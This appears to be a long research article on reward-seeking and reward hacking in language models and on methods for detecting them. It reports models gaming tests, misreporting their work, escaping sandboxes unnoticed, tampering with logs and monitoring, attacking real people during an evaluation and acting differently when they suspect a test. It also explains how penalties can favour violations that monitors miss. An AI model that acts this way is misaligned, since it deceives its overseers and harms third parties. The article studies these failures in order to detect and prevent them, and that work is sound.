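The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may have been less reward-seeking in those exercises or may have recalled the documents less often.

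The team also tested honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
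| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model could avoid a penalty by falsifying records, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The documents did not cause the dishonesty behind the 87%, since the late checkpoint broke its promise about that often before it read any of them. The rate changed more when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and fell to 9%. Good results on honesty tests are therefore harder to interpret, because a model that assumes such a test rewards honesty may behave quite differently elsewhere.

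### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose training had given them a known tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit test files. The documents about graders did not mention this trick.

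| Model | Gap before training to cheat | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for list comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing parties. Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more readily than Kimi did, which fits the larger change in gpt-oss-120b's gap.

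The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short problems, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, which had learned its role less well than the others and came from a model that already favoured the grader. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the fact, and it leaves the method less well tested for the comparison between graders and users.

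The method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so if it found no gap in a new model, the developer could not tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Fine-tuning on millions of words may also have side effects that the team did not look for. Small differences in how persuasive the documents were could have favoured one party throughout, but they cannot easily explain a trend across checkpoints trained on the same documents.

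The rising trend comes from a single training run. The o3 checkpoints also lacked safety training, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* expects such training to strengthen the influence of OpenAI's leadership. But the same commenter points out that gpt-oss-120b, which had already been through safety training, leaned towards the grader before anyone trained it to cheat. Safety training evidently doesn't always remove the tendency.

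### How penalties can favour hidden violations

The obvious response to cheating is to look for it during training and penalize it. Suppose a violation raises the reward by G, and a monitor catches it with probability q and deducts P. The average effect on the reward is G − qP, so training favours the violation whenever

G > qP

A bigger penalty helps only if the monitor catches the violation often enough. In this invented example, G is 1 and P is 5.

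| Violation | Chance of detection | Average effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the test file | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Writing a program that recognizes the test inputs | 0.1 | +0.5 |

Training pushes the model from the first cheat toward the second. If 10 of every 100 rollouts used the first cheat and 2 used the second, the monitor would catch about 9 of the 12. If the model then switched entirely to the second cheat and still cheated in 12 rollouts, the monitor would catch only about 1, and the developer's chart would show detected cheating falling by almost 90%.

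The argument assumes that correcting one kind of violation does not reduce the other. But a model that learns to stop editing test files may also become less willing to cheat in other ways. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* weighs this benefit against the risk of selecting for misconduct that the monitor misses. MacDiarmid and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because when they prevented the cheating, the wider misconduct did not develop either. But when they used safety training on chat prompts, the model's behaviour improved in conversations while the misconduct persisted in agentic work.

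OpenAI's results for o3 show how hard it can be to tell why a model's score improved. In the test with falsified records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of responses at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, which had received further training. Reasoning about the grader and other oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader, and OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell which. In another test, of whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid restrictions, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% after the further training.

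Under GRPO, doubling a penalty doesn't always double its effect. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes models that were trained to sort security alerts and lost points for closing an alert about a real attack. Raising the penalty fivefold had mixed effects. If one of eight rollouts closes the alert and the other seven send it for review, the closure's advantage is −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because a larger penalty widens the spread of rewards and GRPO divides by that spread.

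The same arithmetic changes the rule for when training discourages cheating. Suppose violations are rare enough that a group of eight contains at most one, and all honest rollouts earn the same reward. A violation then has an advantage of +2.47 if it is uncaught and −2.47 if it is caught, as long as P is larger than G. The average is 2.47 × (1 − 2q), so training reinforces the violation whenever the monitor catches less than half of them. With G at 1, P at 10 and q at 0.3, training would discourage cheating under the original rule, because qP is 3, which is more than G. Under GRPO, training would encourage it however much the penalty was increased.

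The chance of detection, q, may also change during training. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), after detected exploits were penalized, the models' written reasoning described their code much less faithfully, and some models described their exploits in innocent-sounding terms that the monitor accepted. A penalty can therefore lower q as well as the amount of cheating. Monitors also make the opposite mistake of flagging honest work. If this happens with probability f, honest work loses fP on average. Cheating then earns a higher average reward than honest work when G > (q − f)P, so a smaller G is enough.

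After releasing a model, developers can turn each case of misbehaviour they catch into a new test and then improve their models' scores on those tests. OpenAI warns that this may keep selecting for misbehaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching.

Repairing an environment so that an exploit stops working brings G to zero for that exploit, so q and P no longer matter. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* also tried this, and the models' reasoning stayed faithful to their code. But a developer has to find the loophole first, and the argument doesn't cover violations that never appear in the rollouts.

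### The fall in measured cheating in late 2026

For much of 2026, evaluators found that leading models cheated frequently on tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects several cases. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. In June, the coding company Cursor used an AI model to review Claude Opus 4.8's work on a set of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known ones that Opus 4.8 had looked up.

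The same month, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains that the cheating made it almost impossible to measure how long a task the model could handle. METR's estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

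Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though UK AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the rules.

By December, some models were doing far better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table gives scores for six of the 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported some of these scores.

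| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios across 11 environments. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is therefore broader than fooling a grader, and its scores aren't directly comparable with METR's.

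OpenAI had the worst result in METR's test in June and the best in Gray Swan's in December. The two tests differ too much to show how large the improvement was, but there are good reasons to think some of it is real. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Developers have also worked on the causes of misconduct. For example, after its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct. If those efforts succeeded, they would have made cheating less rewarding, not just harder to detect.

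The fall could also mean that models have become better at recognizing what a test measures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
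|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. Even without the line, the newer model cheated less than the older one. It may have really improved, or it may have treated the task as a likely test anyway.

The wording of a prompt had also affected cheating in July, when Kouremetis tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). His strictest instructions, which forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. The line that peralice added only told the model what the test was about and did not forbid anything.

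Even so, Fable 5.2's response to the line doesn't prove reward-seeking, because a model that wants to do what people intend could reasonably infer that someone who measures behaviour would like to see honest work. Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their early experiments, before they set the grader's wishes against someone else's. Testing Fable 5.2 with a similar conflict would be more informative. The result also comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

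On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but Gray Swan gave the two models the same score, so at least one benchmark must be missing something the other includes. At first, peralice thought even the 10% came from mistakes by the automatic grader, because Fable 5.2 explained its work so convincingly. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used. It also exploited flaws in a task from a public benchmark. In peralice's judgement, Fable 5.2 makes false claims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly at avoiding easily recognized cheats.

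We would expect this pattern if the selection argument were right, but also if Anthropic had genuinely fixed the easy cases first. The most defensible conclusion is that the newest models commit fewer of the violations that current tests include. It is much less certain that they have become more honest in general. Anthropic's checks before release missed the severe misconduct behind its cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which makes a repeat easier to catch but also makes good scores on those tests somewhat less informative about other behaviour.

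Agents that rarely cheat alone may also cheat more often when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents saw an empty record of their teammates' work, 33% cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

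## What monitoring finds silent failures

To tell whether a model cheats less or has only learned to avoid the cheating that the tests detect, a developer needs a check with different weaknesses from those of the tests. The table compares seven kinds of check.

| Method | What it observes | Typical false alarm | Main cost | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out evaluation | Scores on chosen tasks | A correct answer in unexpected wording | Writing criteria and marking answers | Errors that also fool the evaluation |
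| Trait tracking | How often a chosen trait appears during training | A harmless trait that rises along with quality | Scoring outputs from many checkpoints | A trait that nobody chose |
| Reading the reasoning | What the model writes as it works | A passing thought about the grader | Running a second AI model | Reasoning that the model leaves unwritten |
| Gradient fingerprints | The changes to the weights that would make an output more likely | Honest work that resembles hacking internally | Access to the weights and extra computation | Hacking in nearly every output |
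| Behavioural test | Actions in an invented situation | An action the model had good reason to think harmless | Building realistic situations | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Monitoring real use | Actions during users' own work | A shortcut the user had allowed | Judging thousands of sessions, some of them after harm has occurred | False claims that nothing in the session contradicts |
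| Outside assessment of training | Checkpoints, rewards and training environments | A risky-looking reward that did no damage | Access to confidential material | Faults outside the assessors' brief |

### Held-out evaluations

A held-out evaluation can catch silent failures when its errors are independent of the errors in the training reward. Suppose training has taught a model to give 40 wrong answers in every 100, all of which the reward scores as correct. An evaluation that passes 10% of wrong answers, independently of the reward, would catch about 36 of the 40. An evaluation that made the same errors as the reward would catch none, however many questions it contained.

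Changing the judge is neither necessary nor sufficient for an independent check. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also misjudged their model's refusals. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* exposed the failure because they required something that the model's trick did not supply.

Comparing outputs with an answer key is often the easiest independent check. It revealed the decline of Verma's search agent well before the crash, though exact matching also marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently from the key. An average score can still hide failures on some prompts, so it helps to look separately at the outputs whose reward rose, as Yao and colleagues did with their Newly Rewarded Failure Rate.

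### How many outputs to check

If a fault appears in 1% of a model's outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 18% for 20 outputs and reaches 95% at about 300.

Showing that a new model has the fault more often than the old one takes many more. The usual formula for the number of outputs needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

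Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two models. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300.

Few people will read 4,600 outputs, so an AI judge usually does it, and the judge's mistakes increase the number of outputs needed. Suppose the judge catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It would flag about 1.9% of the old model's outputs and 2.8% of the new one's, and the developer would need about 4,500 outputs from each model. More than half of the flags on the old model's outputs would be false.

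Checking many traits at once also causes false alarms. A developer who compares 100 traits at the 5% level should expect about five even if nothing has changed. Cutting the false-alarm risk for each trait to 0.05% would fix this, but distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would then take about 5,500 outputs per model.

Ordinary test sets are too small to detect very rare faults. If use of the word "goblin" rose from 1 to 2.75 responses per 10,000, the formula shows that a test would need about 96,000 responses per model to detect the rise. OpenAI's word count could detect such a change because a program can search ChatGPT's traffic for a word at almost no cost.

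### Tracing a trait to the training

By the time OpenAI found the reward that favoured goblins, the habit had spread to a model that never had the Nerdy personality. Developers might catch such pressures sooner by measuring them during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can remove the cause of a misaligned trait. Researchers have mostly discussed these pressures without measuring them. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines.

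A separate paper from the University of Cambridge shows what such a measurement can look like. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this formula for the effect of one update:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

The trait score, s, might be 1 for a flattering response and 0 for any other. The weight, w, is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait tend to gain probability. Biologists call this relationship the Price equation and use it to describe how a trait spreads through a population.

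Suppose 20% of a model's responses are flattering, and an update makes those responses 10% more likely on average, raising their share to 22%. The covariance is the average of w × s minus the product of the two averages, or 0.22 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.02, which matches the rise. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy has the same structure, but it compares the starting model with the ideal result of training instead of covering a single update.

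A trait can have a positive covariance with reward even if the reward does not target it. Soubki and colleagues call the result trait hitchhiking and produced it in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run.

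To measure sycophancy, the team gave each model 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested a different one. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so if it is bad at arithmetic, it gains from following a hint that is right 50% of the time. Its reward chart would show accuracy going up, but only its answers to questions with wrong hints would show that the gain came from following hints.

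The covariance estimates closely tracked the measured rise in sycophancy. Because the equation follows from the definitions of w and s, this match shows only that the researchers could estimate the covariance well from a limited number of outputs. They scored the same outputs under the model before and after the update, which should remove much of the random variation from comparing two separate samples.

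The method has other limits. Calculating w requires the updated model, so the formula can only measure a change after it has happened. Someone has to choose the trait and find a way to score it. If no output shows the trait yet, the covariance is zero, and the developer gets no warning. The developer also can't tell from a positive covariance which part of the reward caused the rise, or whether the rise is bad.

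### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second AI model can check that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The reasoning sometimes includes information that the final answer leaves out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, describes an agent asked to update a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

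In that case a monitor could also have found the deletion in the record of the agent's actions. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Developers who penalize reasoning that a monitor flags may remove the sign without removing the behaviour. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing flagged cheating carries the same risk.

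Britain's AI Security Institute tracks how well monitoring works on new models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

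One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra showed no working when it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor can infer less from innocent-looking text when the model can work out more without writing it down.

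Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it on their own. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

A monitor that reads only a model's actions can also miss failures. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor examined their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most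 complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the result measures what the model can do when asked.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Evidence from OpenAI gives this view some support. According to 凤凰网科技, the company's agents tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning stayed transparent as they did so. METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in tampering with the reasoning itself.

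### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of cheating inside the model. In one experiment, each maths prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to use the answer and write a plausible derivation that never mentioned the ID. On one problem, it correctly answered 6 with the ID in the prompt but answered 5 without it.

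The method relies on gradients, which describe how each weight would have to change to make a given response more likely. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an honest solution and a disguised copy would call for different changes, even if the two texts look alike. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect the model's responses, and find the five layers that transform its internal representations the most.
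2. Attach a small set of extra weights to each of these layers. For every response, compute the gradient for the extra weights, without applying the change.
3. Compress each gradient with a fixed random matrix and scale the result to a length of 1. This list of numbers is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, so that similar ones end up together.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacking.
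6. Score every response by its distance from the two centres.

The score is

score = exp(−d_hack) / [exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest)]

where d_hack and d_honest are the squared distances from the two centres. A response with a d_hack of 0.5 and a d_honest of 1.5 gets a score of 0.73, so it probably belongs with the hacks.

Wang and colleagues compared fingerprints with two other methods. In the first, an AI model reads the reasoning and judges whether it shows hacking. The second, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points and makes the model answer immediately. A model that can give the right answer after very little reasoning may have taken a shortcut.

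The table shows approximate F1 scores, which are high only if most flagged responses are hacks and the method also flags most of the hacks.

| Task | Loophole | Reading the reasoning | TRACE | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Disguised hint in the prompt | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Logic questions | Guessing among a few options | 40% | 60% | 80% |

On the maths problems, fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when reading the reasoning scored at most 43% and TRACE at most 53%.

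Even a poor detector can get a high F1 score when hacking is common. If half of the responses are hacks, a detector that flags everything scores 67%, so 80% is less impressive than it may appear. The comparison may also underestimate how well a monitor can detect hacks by reading the reasoning, because the monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion weights, which are weak by the standards of late 2026. On the logic questions, the researchers relied on a stronger model, GPT-5, to read the responses and decide which counted as hacks, though GPT-5 could compare the reasoning with the correct solution.

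To establish which maths and programming responses were hacking, the researchers checked whether the model was right with a correct hint and wrong with an incorrect one. This test is simpler than computing fingerprints, but it requires already knowing about the hint. A reviewer using fingerprints can start without knowing the loophole, provided that the 16 examples contain enough inconsistencies to reveal it. The reviewers in the study were strong AI models.

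The method got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, which happened around step 20 of the maths run. The clustering algorithm favours groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between both clusters. A developer would therefore have to use the method early in training, and would need access to the weights. Wang and colleagues also tried classifiers that read the model's activations, like the probe that failed for Wen and colleagues. These classifiers did better than that probe but worse than fingerprints at most stages of training.

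Detection also helped repair the models. The team stopped training before hacking took over, sampled new responses, and kept only those with correct answers. They filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy after this fine-tuning. For maths and programming, an answer counts only if it does not depend on the hint.

| Training | Maths (%) | Programming (%) | Logic (%) |
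|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Loophole present, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

Filtering with fingerprints gave the best results on all three tasks, but on maths it beat TRACE by only about two points and did far worse than training without the loophole. In programming, fine-tuning on badly filtered examples made the model worse than before. If the developer can find the hint, removing it from the prompts is clearly the better remedy.

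Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from rollouts flagged as hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This also prevented hacks that their monitors had missed, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

### Tests that models recognize

Behavioural tests can reveal misconduct before release, but current models often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

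A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure how much this awareness affects behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal state during automated audits. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audit results are too good, too bad or about right.

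If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing can greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the developer will measure a rate of about 2.3%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use will be 9.2%, about four times as high. More test runs would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

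The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July. Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, using software they might use. In simulated reruns, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

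The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real targets for fictional ones can do as much damage as one that disregards the harm. It also means accepting some false alarms from models that correctly identified a harmless exercise.

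Experiments that change what a model believes are more informative than counts of suspicious remarks. In a crude version, peralice added a line about a benchmark. Højmark and colleagues used documents to change beliefs with more control when they measured reward-seeking.

More realistic tests would help too, and AI auditors can produce them in large numbers. These auditors are models that converse with another model in many scenarios and look for unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to investigate models with behaviours planted in their system prompts. The auditor hacked the first two rewards they tried by learning to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

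Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms on models with no planted behaviour. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. However, its realism score was only 14.0, close to Opus 4.6's 13.1, so models may still realize that it is investigating them. Rosu and Wang also cite work showing that production auditing systems mostly fail against models deliberately trained to resist them.

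### Monitoring real use

Records of real work largely avoid this problem, because the tasks come from users. Zhang's team at Transluce examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. The team looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making misleading or false claims about the work, such as calling an unfinished task complete. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

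An AI judge read each session using a detailed rubric. It counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse.

| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

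The rate for each behaviour is about 1.1% when both sources are combined. The figure of around 2% in the study's summary covers only the public dataset. In the severe cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Some reasoned that they should not disable tests, then disabled them without saying so.

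Someone who read 20 of the SWE-chat sessions would have had a 68% chance of seeing no severe monitor evasion. At the same rate, a company whose agents complete 100,000 similar sessions a month would have about 1,900 cases a month.

The difference between the two sources is larger than chance can explain, but its cause is unclear. Transluce's staff may give clearer instructions, use different models or set different tasks. A rate from one group of users is therefore a poor estimate for another. The study also can't be used to rank the models, because sessions weren't randomly assigned to them. A developer who wants to know whether a new model oversells less would have to give the old and new models comparable work.

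Zhang and colleagues designed the rubrics to avoid false alarms in severe cases, and they checked examples by hand. The severe cases are therefore more likely to be real, but the judge is also more likely to have missed some. The judge had only the transcript, so it might not flag a subtly wrong program that an agent sincerely described as correct. A study of finished sessions also can't show whether training caused the misconduct, so a developer would still have to trace it to a reward.

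### Outside assessment of training runs

Developers choose most of these checks themselves and decide which results to publish. Outside assessors can bring different methods and have less reason to hope for a clean result. Apollo Research tests new models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists the findings for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

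A model can do well in one assessor's tests and badly in another's. In July, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. The same model had cheated often in METR's tests. Scheming and cheating on a task are different failures, so the findings don't conflict, but someone who read only Apollo's would not have learned about the cheating.

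Most outside tests examine a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo has called for third-party assessments of whole training runs, including the checkpoints, reward signals, training environments and supervised fine-tuning. Checkpoints matter because later training can remove the signs of a problem. In OpenAI's test with falsified records, the misconduct seen in a late checkpoint of o3 had almost disappeared in the released model. An assessor with only the released model would see a near-perfect score and have no reason to ask how it came about.

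Access to the rewards would help show whether an evaluation was held out. For GPT-5's sycophancy tests, an assessor with access to the training setup could check this without running the model. If the tests and the reward used the same grader, the assessor could regrade the responses using criteria that were not used in training.

Such access exposes a company's most valuable secrets, and a full assessment would take much longer than testing one model. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI for embedded evaluations. Assessors who work inside a company can see more, but the quality of their evidence still depends on their methods. If nobody scored a trait during the run and no assessor thinks to look for it, the company and the assessors will both miss it.
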